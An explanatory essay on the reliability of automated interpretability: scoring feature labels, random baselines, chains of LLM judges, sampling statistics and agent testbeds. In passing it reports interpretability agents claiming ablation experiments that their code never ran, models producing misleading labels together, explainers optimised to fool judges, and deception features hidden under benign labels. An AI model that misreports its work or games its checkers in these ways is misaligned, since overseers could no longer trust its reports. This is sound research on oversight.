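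Some errors came from ambiguous wording in the labels. English speakers disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003, so a scorer has to choose. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free prose with a structured language for describing features. The new labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent. A precisely worded label can still be wrong, though the error is easier to catch.

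### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, asked which scores can tell a correct label from one that is too broad or too narrow. They imagine a neuron that is active on pets, tested on six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall and precision have the same meaning as before, and overlap is the number of pictures that fit the label and also activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these:

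| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, the label "animal" scores as high as "pet" on recall, and "dog" scores as high as "pet" on precision. Only the overlap score is highest for "pet". Researchers often check a label by showing people the images or passages that most activate the neuron and asking whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall.

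They turned the example into two tests. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the positive examples from a neuron's correct concept, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds as many false positives as there are true ones. A sound score should fall in both tests. Only five of the 18 measures, including ordinary correlation, passed both reliably.

OpenAI's version of correlation failed the extra-labels test because of how it samples inputs. It takes half the test inputs from the strongest activations and half at random. With this sampling, the score fell noticeably for only about 60% of real neurons, compared with over 99% when the researchers sampled all inputs evenly. On neurons whose function they already knew, evenly sampled correlation was the best of the measures at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, and OpenAI's version was among the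 worst.

Detection has a similar weakness. Paulo and colleagues tested labels on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. The share of correct answers on an evenly split set like this is called balanced accuracy, and it also failed the extra-labels test. The problem is that counterexamples are rare among random passages. If one ordinary passage in 200 mentions Texas, 100 random inactive passages contain an average of 0.5 counterexamples to the Texas label, which lowers its score by about a quarter of a percentage point. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive passages needs work. Passages about Texas without basketball would be a much harder test, but someone has to suspect the mistake before choosing them.

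Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues studied labels for what activates a neuron, so a score that passes may still not measure the neuron's effect on the rest of the network.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A label might also be accurate but reveal nothing the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on these models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

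In many cases the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The difference was clearer in small models than in larger ones. As a further control, the researchers took a trained model and replaced the numbers that represent each word with fresh random noise every time the word appeared. Fuzzing scores then fell to roughly chance, so the scorer was not just approving every label.

The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on, say, "return". "The word 'return'" is then a correct label and gets a high score, but the score isn't evidence that the SAE found something the network learned to compute.

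Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract than a word. In the random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The researchers regard this variety as a rough sign of abstraction rather than a measure of it.

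*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such comparisons routine. Its title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number, and some came out positive by chance. The paper shows a similar result with BERT, an older language model, whose activations appeared to carry information about whether a film review was positive even when its weights were entirely random.

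The proposed remedy is to state an alternative explanation and test the result against it. To find out whether a result depends on training, a researcher can randomise the model's weights, run the same method again, and repeat this *B* times. If the real model beats every random version, the *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 random versions are enough to get below 0.05. To answer other questions, the researcher could randomise only one block of the network or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Several of these controls take little computing. According to the paper, beating a random network is a low bar, and exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses is exempt from this testing.

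Random baselines do not help when two explanations fit the real model equally well, which the paper considers the deeper problem. It treats an explanation *e* as a device for answering questions about the model and defines its error as

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer that *e* gives)

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. In the five-token example, "basketball" and "references to Texas" had the same error once "Austin" was gone. Repeating the test on more match reports from Dallas would have made the estimate of that error more precise without separating the labels. The researcher has to ask a different kind of question, such as what happens in Boston, or what the model does when the feature is suppressed. Simplicity is not always a way out, because two incompatible explanations can be equally simple.

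Better methods alone may not solve these problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines, are statistical precautions that researchers added case by case. That seems true of labels. The correlation formula has not changed since 2023, but its results are more trustworthy when researchers sample evenly and include a control.

### Finding out what went wrong

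A feature's label might score 0.55 on detection, barely above chance. Asking a better model for a new label will help if the first explainer missed a pattern, but not if the feature has no pattern. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool for telling these two cases apart and applied it to 16,384 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B. Three language models labelled each feature, and each label received a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score. The embedding score compares numerical summaries and takes little compute.

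A user of the tool first compares pairs of similar features. In one pair, a feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both could have accurate labels, so the user could see that the SAE had divided the words arbitrarily only by comparing the two features. The user then decides whether each remaining feature's labels fit its passages. If they don't, the user records whether the explainers missed a spelling pattern, missed a pattern in the context, or had no pattern to find.

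Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting SAE features by how well they had been explained. They labelled some features by hand, and a classifier extended their decisions to the rest. Across the three researchers, 45–51% of features were well explained, 43–46% were active on passages with no coherent pattern, and only 5–9% were cases where the explainer had missed something. If these judgements are right, many bad scores come from the SAE, and better explainers would not improve them.

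The percentages are unreliable because the classifier was poor. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one of them labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the decisions extended by the classifier scored 0.23–0.29, and the experts' manual decisions scored 0.60–0.65. These manual decisions still leaned in the same direction as the percentages, with 61 judgements that a feature had no pattern and 20 that the explainers had missed one. But the reference set is one person's reading of the categories, so it can't establish who was right.

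More worryingly, when the researchers replaced the experts with fixed cut-offs on the scores, the cut-offs classified 58% of the patternless features in the reference set as well explained. The tool has no category for a scorer's mistakes, so users can only suspect one when the scores conflict with each other or with the passages. Of the three experts, one ignored the scores, another said they had hardly influenced any decision, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement because of them.

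### What a high score supports

Suppose that in a detection test, a scorer using the label recognises 95 of 100 active passages and rejects 95 of 100 inactive ones. If the feature is active in 0.01% of passages, a million passages contain 100 active ones, and the scorer would pick out 95 of them. It would also pick out 5% of the 999,900 inactive passages, or about 50,000. Only about one in 530 of the passages it picked out would activate the feature. Some of those errors might be the scorer's fault rather than the label's, but we can't tell how many from the 95% score.

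A researcher who finds this feature active in a suspicious conversation therefore has good reason to think the label describes what the feature picked up there, provided the conversation resembles the test passages and the activation is not unusually weak. But the researcher has little reason to expect the feature to be active in the next conversation that fits the label. The detection score also doesn't measure whether the model uses the feature to produce its answer.

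Someone who searches the labels for "deception" can also miss a relevant feature whose label scores well. A feature labelled "polite refusals" might be active on thousands of ordinary refusals and on the few occasions when the model conceals something. Its label would score well because a test drawn from ordinary text would contain almost none of those occasions.

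## If another AI checks the explanation, what checks the checker?

When an explanation is too long to score with a detection test, researchers often use a judge model to check whether it is right. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026) describes a system that runs this kind of check before users see the explanation. One language model turns the output of a numerical explanation method into prose. Another checks whether the prose is faithful to that output, coherent, complete and free of unsupported claims, then accepts it or sends it back for revision.

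The checker is also a neural network, which leads to a regress:

1. A researcher believes explanation *E* because judge *J* accepted it.
2. *J*'s verdict is a good reason to believe *E* only if *J* is reliable about explanations of that kind.
3. *J* is a neural network, and people understand it no better than they understand the explainer.
4. The researcher therefore needs a reason to think that *J* is reliable. If that reason is the verdict of another network, *K*, the same question arises about *K*.

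In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) argues that such "infinite monitoring chains" are inevitable when people don't know the right answers and don't want to take the experts on trust. The regress shows that adding more judges of the same kind doesn't settle whether to believe them, but it doesn't show that *E* is false or that *J* is a bad judge.

### An ancient trilemma

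Philosophers have known this problem since antiquity. Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* records several arguments Greek sceptics gave for suspending judgement, three of which are now known as Agrippa's trilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* reconstructs it, anyone who gives a reason for a belief can be asked for a reason for that reason, and the chain must go on forever, loop back on itself, or stop at something unsupported.

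If every AI judge needs another to check it, the chain has to stop somewhere, so in practice the last judge goes unchecked. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) presented MechEvalAgent, an agent that checks the work of interpretability agents. It checks whether the code follows the research plan, whether another agent can reproduce the findings, and whether the findings hold in new settings. Tan's team found agents claiming to have run ablation studies, which disable a component to see what changes, when their code contained no such experiment. But Tan said that his team doesn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

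Checking is circular when models from one family evaluate each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, used a single model family for all its agents and judges. It compared verdicts on code quality with reference scores for 54 directories of code. Human experts had scored only 15 of these, and a model calibrated on the experts had scored the other 39. Most of the measured agreement was therefore agreement with a model, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

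Kim and colleagues describe automated labelling as "self-referential" for similar reasons. Even in their own tool, Llama 3.1 70B was both one of the three explainers and the scorer. They accept that a model may favour its own work, but argue that sorting passages leaves less room for favouritism than rating quality does. That seems right about favouritism, but sorting wouldn't help if Llama misunderstood a pattern in the same way when writing the label and when scoring it.

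The chain can also stop at a benchmark that nobody has examined. Sextus objects that whoever assumes something without proof has no answer to an opponent who assumes the opposite. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most systems either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections. Published human explanations can serve as an answer key instead, but the key may be wrong. Haklay and colleagues found cases where their agent's explanations were more accurate than the published ones, so a simple comparison would have marked the agent down for better answers. The model behind the agent had also apparently memorised the published findings for at least one task.

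### Random, shared and selected errors

Whether another judge helps depends on the kind of mistake it has to catch. If a judge's mistakes are random, its verdicts vary between runs, and researchers can remove many of the mistakes by asking several times and taking the majority verdict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, rerunning an unchanged set of tests typically changed at most one result. Such consistency suggests little random error, but a judge can also be consistently wrong.

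An explainer and a judge can share a systematic error, one that recurs whenever the circumstances are the same. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which tested language models on Romanian legislation, warns that if commercial models learn from similar data, a judge may miss the most widespread failures. Judges also have biases, such as preferring their own outputs or a certain style, and *Who judges the judges?* (2026) notes that these biases can amplify the errors of the models being assessed.

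An explainer and a judge can also share an error because they saw the same evidence. The label "references to Texas" fitted all twenty passages the explainer received, so a judge that saw only those passages would probably accept it, however capable the judge was. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what three judges saw. The judges' prices differed 10- to 17-fold, but across seven benchmarks, what a judge saw mattered more than which judge it was. Most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed, so the general finding is better supported than their explanation of it. For the Texas label, the finding suggests that showing the judge a report of a game in Boston would help more than paying for a better judge.

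A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how far shared errors distort its results. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, define a judge's bias as the share of answers it accepts minus the share that are really correct:

bias = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b*

For labels, *b* is the share that are correct, *p* is the share of correct labels that the judge accepts, and *q* is the share of incorrect labels that it rejects. Suppose 60% of labels are correct and the judge is right about 90% of all labels. If it accepts every correct label, all its mistakes are false acceptances, so *q* is 0.75 and the bias is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The estimated share of correct labels would then be 70%. If all its mistakes were false rejections, the estimate would be 50%. A judge with 90% accuracy could therefore rank two explainers in the wrong order even if their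 true shares of correct labels differed by almost 20 percentage points.

Shared mistakes can make a better explainer look worse. If an explainer makes the same mistake as the judge, the judge marks the answer correct, and if the explainer fixes the mistake, the judge marks it wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can reverse a whole ranking. On yes-or-no questions, if every candidate is right wherever the judge is right, the most accurate candidate gets the lowest score.

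Researchers can correct for a judge's bias by collecting some verified labels and measuring how far the judge departs from them. But when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of verified labels needed by more than half. If a team would need 1,000 verified labels without a judge, it would still need at least 500 with one, even if the judge gave a million verdicts. This limit is likely to apply when the explainer is one of the most capable models available.

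Optimisation can cause a third kind of error by making a judge's rare mistakes common. A judge might reject 99% of false labels but accept those with a certain kind of precise-sounding detail. An explainer that was never trained against the judge will rarely write such labels. If developers train the explainer to raise its score from the judge, it may learn to write them often, and the 99% rate they measured before training will no longer apply.

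*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that developers already use judges' verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning and to filter synthetic training data. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that biased judges encourage confident fabrication that matches the judge's biases. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the material the answers had to be consistent with. The revised answers were worse than the originals on instruction following and question answering.

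All of these errors can happen without any intent to deceive. Researchers have also shown that language models can produce misleading feature labels together, and Kim and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to keep people involved.

### Ending the chain in a measurement

Foundationalist philosophers reply to the trilemma that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs. Many of them hold that experience justifies such beliefs, even though it is sometimes misleading. A measurement could play a similar role in interpretability. *Grading the Graders* (2026) sorts methods of checking language models' reasoning into six levels and examines where each method's ground truth comes from and what its verdict guarantees. If the ground truth comes from running the target model, the chain of checks doesn't need another judge at that point.

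The "previous-token head" from the first section is a good test because its label is simple. The head belongs to Pythia-160M, a small language model, and human researchers had named it while studying how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Haklay and colleagues' agent did not consistently find the pattern the name implies, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on ordinary text and got the 42% figure.

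That figure comes from running the model and counting, so anyone can repeat it without relying on a language model's judgment. But people still chose what to count and in which text. They could have used sentences like the one about Mary and John instead of ordinary text, or measured the average attention on the previous token instead of how often that token received the most attention.

Someone also has to judge whether 42% is enough to justify the name. If a head picked one of 50 earlier tokens at random, it would pick the previous one 2% of the time, so this head might well have an unusual preference for it. But 42% is less than half, and Haklay and colleagues only question the name. The count also doesn't establish what the head does with the information. Finding that out would take an intervention, and someone would have to judge the result of that too.

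To end the chain here, researchers would have to say in advance which measurement would count against the label. For example, they could restate it as "the previous token receives the most attention in at least 90% of ordinary passages". A result of 42% would refute that claim without a judge. People could still argue about whether 90% is the right threshold, but they wouldn't have to trust a network to do so.

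Most labels are harder to restate in this way. Running the target model shows how active a feature is on each passage, but in automated tests a language model usually still has to decide which passages count as "references to Texas". Tan's three checks also differ in how much judgement they need. Whether the code runs and reproduces a number can mostly be measured, but he notes that even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise.

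### Easier checks, mutual support and reliability

A chain of judges might also be harmless if each checking task were easier than the last. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, argues that this is the case. Writing a long answer is hard, but a judge comparing two answers only has to choose one or call a tie. Simple arithmetic can then reveal some of the judges' errors, even when nobody knows which judgments are correct. Suppose two judges assess the same 100 labels, and one accepts 90 while the other accepts 60. They must disagree on at least 30 labels, and exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so at least one judge has made 15 or more mistakes.

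The same arithmetic can't show which judge is worse, and it can't reveal an error if both judges accept the same 90 labels for the same bad reason. A judge can also correctly pick the better of two explanations when both are false, so using an easier check works only if passing it is good evidence that *E* is true. The chain of checks must also end at something that people can do themselves or leave to a small trusted checker.

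Explanations could also support each other. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by belonging to a system of beliefs that support each other, which is close to Cammarata's comparison of interpretation to a crossword. The main objection is that a system can be coherent but cut off from the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reader and a swimmer who swap all their beliefs. Each set is as coherent as before, but the reader now believes that she is swimming. An explainer could likewise write a hundred labels that fit together because it wrote them all to fit one story. Even in a crossword, words that cross correctly can be wrong if they don't match the clues. Anyone relying on mutual support would have to show that the explanations came from separate evidence and that enough of them had passed tests on the target model.

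A check can easily stop providing separate evidence if the checker sees the explainers' conclusions first. Kim and colleagues treated consensus among three explainers as a sign of reliability and showed it to human experts. One expert read the consensus before the passages and later had to reverse three judgements, which the researchers attribute to anchoring. They did not see this bias in the other two experts, who read the passages first.

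Reliabilists hold instead that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable. If so, a researcher with a reliable judge doesn't need a second judge to check it. Defenders of this view would have to show that the judge is reliable on the kind of explanation in question, including explanations optimised to pass its checks. A regulator choosing between two judges would still need a way to find out which is reliable.

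### Do human experts face the same regress?

Nobody can verify an expert's judgement by inspecting the expert's brain, and experts mostly get their credentials from other experts. Experts also disagree with each other. In a set of more than 5,000 human judgements comparing chatbots' answers, people agreed 80% of the time. The three researchers who tested Kim and colleagues' tool agreed only moderately to substantially about why features were hard to explain, scoring 0.48 to 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no outside standard can validate a single expert's judgement either.

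People are still easier to hold to account than judge models. If a person approves a faulty audit report, others can ask why, and the person may lose their job or reputation. A judge model has nothing comparable to lose, though the company relying on its verdict does.

Experts also learn from different teachers and different cases, so a second expert has a better chance of catching a mistake than a second model trained on similar data. This advantage may be smaller in interpretability, a young field where researchers read many of the same papers. If Cammarata is right about the neuron for cats' faces and the fronts of cars, many researchers made the same mistake about it for years.

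Medicine and interpretability may differ most in their track records. Doctors often find out whether a treatment worked, and over generations people have learned which kinds of medical judgement to rely on. Interpretability researchers seldom find out what the true explanation was, so neither they nor their models have a comparable record.

Researchers could start checking judge models by testing them on cases with known answers. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends testing a medical judge regularly on a fixed set of such cases and raising an alert if its performance moves more than 5% from its baseline. People have to establish the answers first, but studies often use few people. The median was three among the 36 studies in the review that involved human validators.

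## What can checking a sample by hand establish?

People can't check every label that a language model writes, but they can check a few hundred at random and use the results to estimate an upper limit on how many of the others are wrong. Factory inspectors do the same with goods. The method works only if the sample is fair and the reviewers can recognise a wrong label.

### What a clean sample shows

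Suppose a language model has labelled ten million features, and a share *p* of the labels is wrong. A reviewer picks *n* labels at random. Each has a probability of 1 − *p* of being right, so the chance that the reviewer finds no errors is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

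For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* checks without an error, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the error rate, because a higher rate would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean checks the bound is 1%, and an error rate of 1% would still mean 100,000 wrong labels out of ten million.

The total number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks limit the error rate equally well for a hundred thousand labels or ten million. At ten minutes per label, the checks take 50 hours. To limit the error rate to one in 100,000, reviewers would need to check 300,000 labels and find no errors, which would take about 25 person-years. Even then, up to 100 of the ten million labels could be wrong.

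Ten minutes is probably not an overestimate. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a study of an image model in which people had to use five images to work out what a neuron responded to, then predict its activity on other images. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two neurons.

Real samples usually contain errors. One error in 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

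### Ten labels in ten million

A low average error rate may not be enough for a safety decision, which can depend on very few labels. Suppose only ten of the ten million labels matter for safety, perhaps because their features are active when the model conceals something. The chance that a sample of 300 contains any of them is about

300 × 10 / 10,000,000 = 0.0003 = 0.03%

Even if all ten were wrong, the audit would almost certainly give the same result. Reviewers would have to check about 2.6 million labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten.

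Drug safety researchers have the same difficulty with rare side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a drug is harmless because a trial recorded no harm, and recommends asking how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly the investigators looked. The rule of three gives only an upper limit, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, if 300 checks find no errors, there could still be 100,000 wrong labels, or none.

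### Choosing which labels to check

Reviewers can do better by dividing the labels into groups and sampling each group separately (stratified sampling). Suppose 10,000 of the ten million labels mention deception, weapons or other high-stakes topics. A reviewer with time for 300 checks examines 200 labels from this group and 100 from the rest, and finds no errors. The upper bound on the error rate is then 1.5% for the high-stakes group, or 150 labels. For the rest it is 3%, or about 300,000 labels, which is three times the bound the reviewer would have reached by spreading all 300 checks across the full set.

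To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, the reviewer has to weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used the same correction when selecting images for people to check a single label. Most concepts are rare, so a small random set of images may contain no examples. The researchers had an inexpensive image model guess where the concept appeared, and favoured images that both seemed likely to contain it and activated the neuron strongly. This reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images. They also gave every image at least a small chance of selection, so that people could still see examples the image model had missed.

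If researchers group features by the wording of their labels, a feature involved in concealment but labeled "polite refusals" will go into the large group and probably won't be checked. Researchers could instead group features by evidence that doesn't come from the explainer, such as whether a feature is active in transcripts where the model is known to have deceived someone. But they would need such transcripts, and a feature active only in a kind of deception nobody has recorded would still go into the large group.

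The explainer and its developers also shouldn't be able to predict the checks. If they know which labels reviewers will examine, they can improve only those. Auditors can prevent this by drawing the sample after the labels are final and testing the sampled labels on new passages or with new interventions. This keeps the sample representative, but it doesn't help with errors that reviewers can't recognise.

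When developers change the target model or the explainer, the old sample no longer represents the current labels. Barez and colleagues recommend re-evaluating earlier analyses after either change. But repeated audits can produce a clean result by chance. If 1% of 10 million labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. A developer who corrects the few errors found and draws a new sample each time has a roughly even chance of a clean result within 14 attempts, although almost all of the 100,000 wrong labels remain. Readers therefore need the results of the failed audits to interpret the clean one.

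### How reliable are the reviewers?

The rule of three assumes that reviewers catch every wrong label in the sample. If they catch only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*). For example, if reviewers miss half of all errors and find none in 300 labels, they can conclude only that at most 2% of labels are wrong. If they always miss a certain kind of error, the sample puts no limit on how common it is.

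Reviewers also reject correct labels. When Oikarinen and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether images showed a given concept, about 13% of the answers were wrong, even though the researchers had chosen clear concepts such as lizards. If reviewers made mistakes about whole labels at the same rate, they would reject about 39 of 300 labels when every label was correct and about 41 when 1% were wrong. That difference is too small to detect with one sample. Taking the majority verdict of three reviewers would reduce the error rate from 13% to about 5% if their mistakes were independent.

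Agreement between reviewers varies widely from study to study. For *From Input to Output*, two researchers with experience of SAEs independently rated how well 40 of the agent's explanations connected a feature's inputs to its outputs. One researcher's pass-or-fail verdicts matched those of an automatic score on 95% of the explanations, and the other's matched on 92.5%, so the two researchers disagreed with each other on at most five of the 40. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), agreement among the nine evaluators averaged 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they rated the faithfulness of explanations, two evaluators gave the same score 30% of the time.

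The paper attributes this to evaluators with different expertise using the rating scale differently, and notes that their scores were usually within one point of each other. That may be right, but it doesn't make a single reviewer's score much more useful, because differences between the explanations accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the faithfulness scores.

Other studies can't show whether reviewers agree. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had people rate 342 features, mostly without knowing which method had produced them, but only one person rated each feature. The two raters for *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), who were among its authors, expected to have made mistakes in both directions. They might have been too confident about features that did several things, and might have missed features that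 were too abstract to spot.

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had two annotators look for a pattern in the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT. Both annotators found one for 20 of 25 neurons. They also both found one for 27 of 33 randomly chosen directions, but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences.

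The patterns were present in the sentences, but they depended on which collection the sentences came from. One neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when the researchers used questions from Quora. With sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events or to dates at the start of a sentence. With sentences from novels, neither the Quora nor the Wikipedia interpretation fitted. Across four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

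A reviewer who checked the label "questions about songs" against Quora would probably approve it, and so would other reviewers. The annotators in this study came up with the misleading readings themselves, so the study doesn't measure how often people accept a false label written by a model. People might accept such a label even more readily. Barez and colleagues warn that automated analyses can look so rigorous that researchers trust them too much.

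Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several text datasets. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt, 2020) argues more generally that the field has relied too much on intuitions about individual examples and should turn those intuitions into hypotheses that a test could refute.

A label can also be correct and still not identify its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) analysed labels, mostly of three words or fewer, that people had written for 722 features. Picking out one feature among 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and the labels supplied about 6.65. With 2.85 bits missing, a label could refer to about seven features (2^2.85). A reviewer who looks at one label at a time could approve the labels for all seven without noticing that they don't tell the features apart.

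### Anthropic's check of 186 readings

Researchers also use small hand-checked samples to validate an automatic grader, which then grades the rest. For *C²R* (2026), three people repeated a language model's task of predicting when features would be active. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74. Probably most of the predictions were easy, and the differences in score depended on the few hard ones.

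*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, measured how often an activation reader described Claude Opus 4.6 as suspecting that it was being tested. They used an automatic grader to sort the readings. Two of the researchers then graded 186 readings by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

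If the 186 were a random sample, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement:

[*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *a* is the observed agreement of 0.97, *n* is 186, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 93% to 99%, so the grader might disagree with the authors on 1% to 7% of readings.

Small error rates could matter a great deal here, because the researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if the grader flagged any one of 50 readings from it. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of readings at random, it would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78% of transcripts in which no reading mentioned a test. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The grader must therefore wrongly flag far fewer than 3% of readings from ordinary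 coding transcripts, which the 97% figure alone could not have shown.

Even perfect agreement between a person and the grader would show only that the grader reads the text correctly. If the activation reader writes "this is a safety evaluation context", both will count it as a mention of a test, even if the activation reader made it up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe what the model believes, and they used other experiments to test whether the activation reader's descriptions were true.

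The same two-author method gives weaker evidence for another of the paper's graders, which marked audit reports. The authors graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs, so the match can't be used to estimate the grader's error rate on new reports. Even if the grader had matched them on 22 new reports, its error rate could still have been as high as 13%.

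### Reviewing 5% of explanations

Barez and colleagues propose hand-checked samples as the first of five guardrails for automated interpretability. Auditors would draw a fixed share of the explanations at random, for example 5%, and give them to human experts. The sample should cover different types of feature and mechanism as well as easy and hard cases. If the experts also receive explanations that automatic checks have flagged or other methods have verified, they should not know which are which.

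Hiding this information is a sensible precaution against the kind of anchoring that Kim and colleagues saw in one of their experts. Auditors should still calculate the error rate from only the randomly drawn labels, since the flagged ones are likely to be worse than average.

A fixed percentage is harder to defend, because the strength of a sample depends mostly on its absolute size:

| Explanations | Reviewed at 5% | Time at ten minutes each | Errors that a clean sample still allows |
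|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | under 2 hours | 50 (25%) |
| 10,000 | 500 | 83 hours | about 60 (0.6%) |
| 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 42 person-years | about 60 (0.0006%) |

Checking 5% of 200 explanations is too little to show much. Checking 5% of ten million gives an extremely tight bound on the error rate, but few organisations would pay for 500,000 checks. If ten of those explanations matter for safety, the sample still has a 60% chance of missing all of them. It would make more sense to base the number of checks on the error rate that is acceptable for the decision, and to review every high-stakes explanation if there are few enough.

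### A single explanation that nobody can check

Random sampling works for labels because a reviewer can judge each one separately. An account of a whole circuit is a single explanation, so a reviewer can only sample its parts. An account of Haklay and colleagues' 64-head circuit would include about 900 experimental results. If a reviewer repeated a random 300 of them and found no errors, up to seven of the 900 could still be wrong. Seven bad labels out of 900 would hardly matter to someone searching for features, but one bad result could undermine the whole account if the other steps depend on it.

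Even if all 900 results were correct, the account's conclusion from them could be wrong, and repeating the experiments would not reveal the mistake. Sampling from a larger collection of such accounts wouldn't help either, because the reviewer couldn't tell which ones were wrong and so couldn't count the errors.

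## Do interpretability agents find the right answer when the answer is known?

A reviewer who can't judge whether an agent's explanation of a circuit is right can still measure how often the agent is right about other circuits. This requires *testbeds*, models or functions whose correct explanation researchers already know. Researchers have made testbeds by writing functions and small networks, training language models to hide a behaviour, and reusing circuits that people had already explained.

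### How an agent investigates a component

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an interpretability agent called HyVE. One of the networks they tested it on reads a sequence of letters and computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "c, x, a" the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. The agent gets a few inputs with their outputs and a list of the components in the circuit, and it has to work out what each component does:

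1. It observes the component by writing and running code that records activations. In the letter-counting network, it noticed that the first layer's MLP produced outputs of a different size at "x" than at other letters.
2. It forms a hypothesis, in this case that the MLP detects "x".
3. It plans an intervention and writes down which result would support or refute the hypothesis. Here the plan was to copy the MLP's activation from an "x" to another letter and the other way round. If the MLP detects "x", the network's output should change as if the letters had changed.
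4. If the result refutes the hypothesis, it proposes a new one and tests that.

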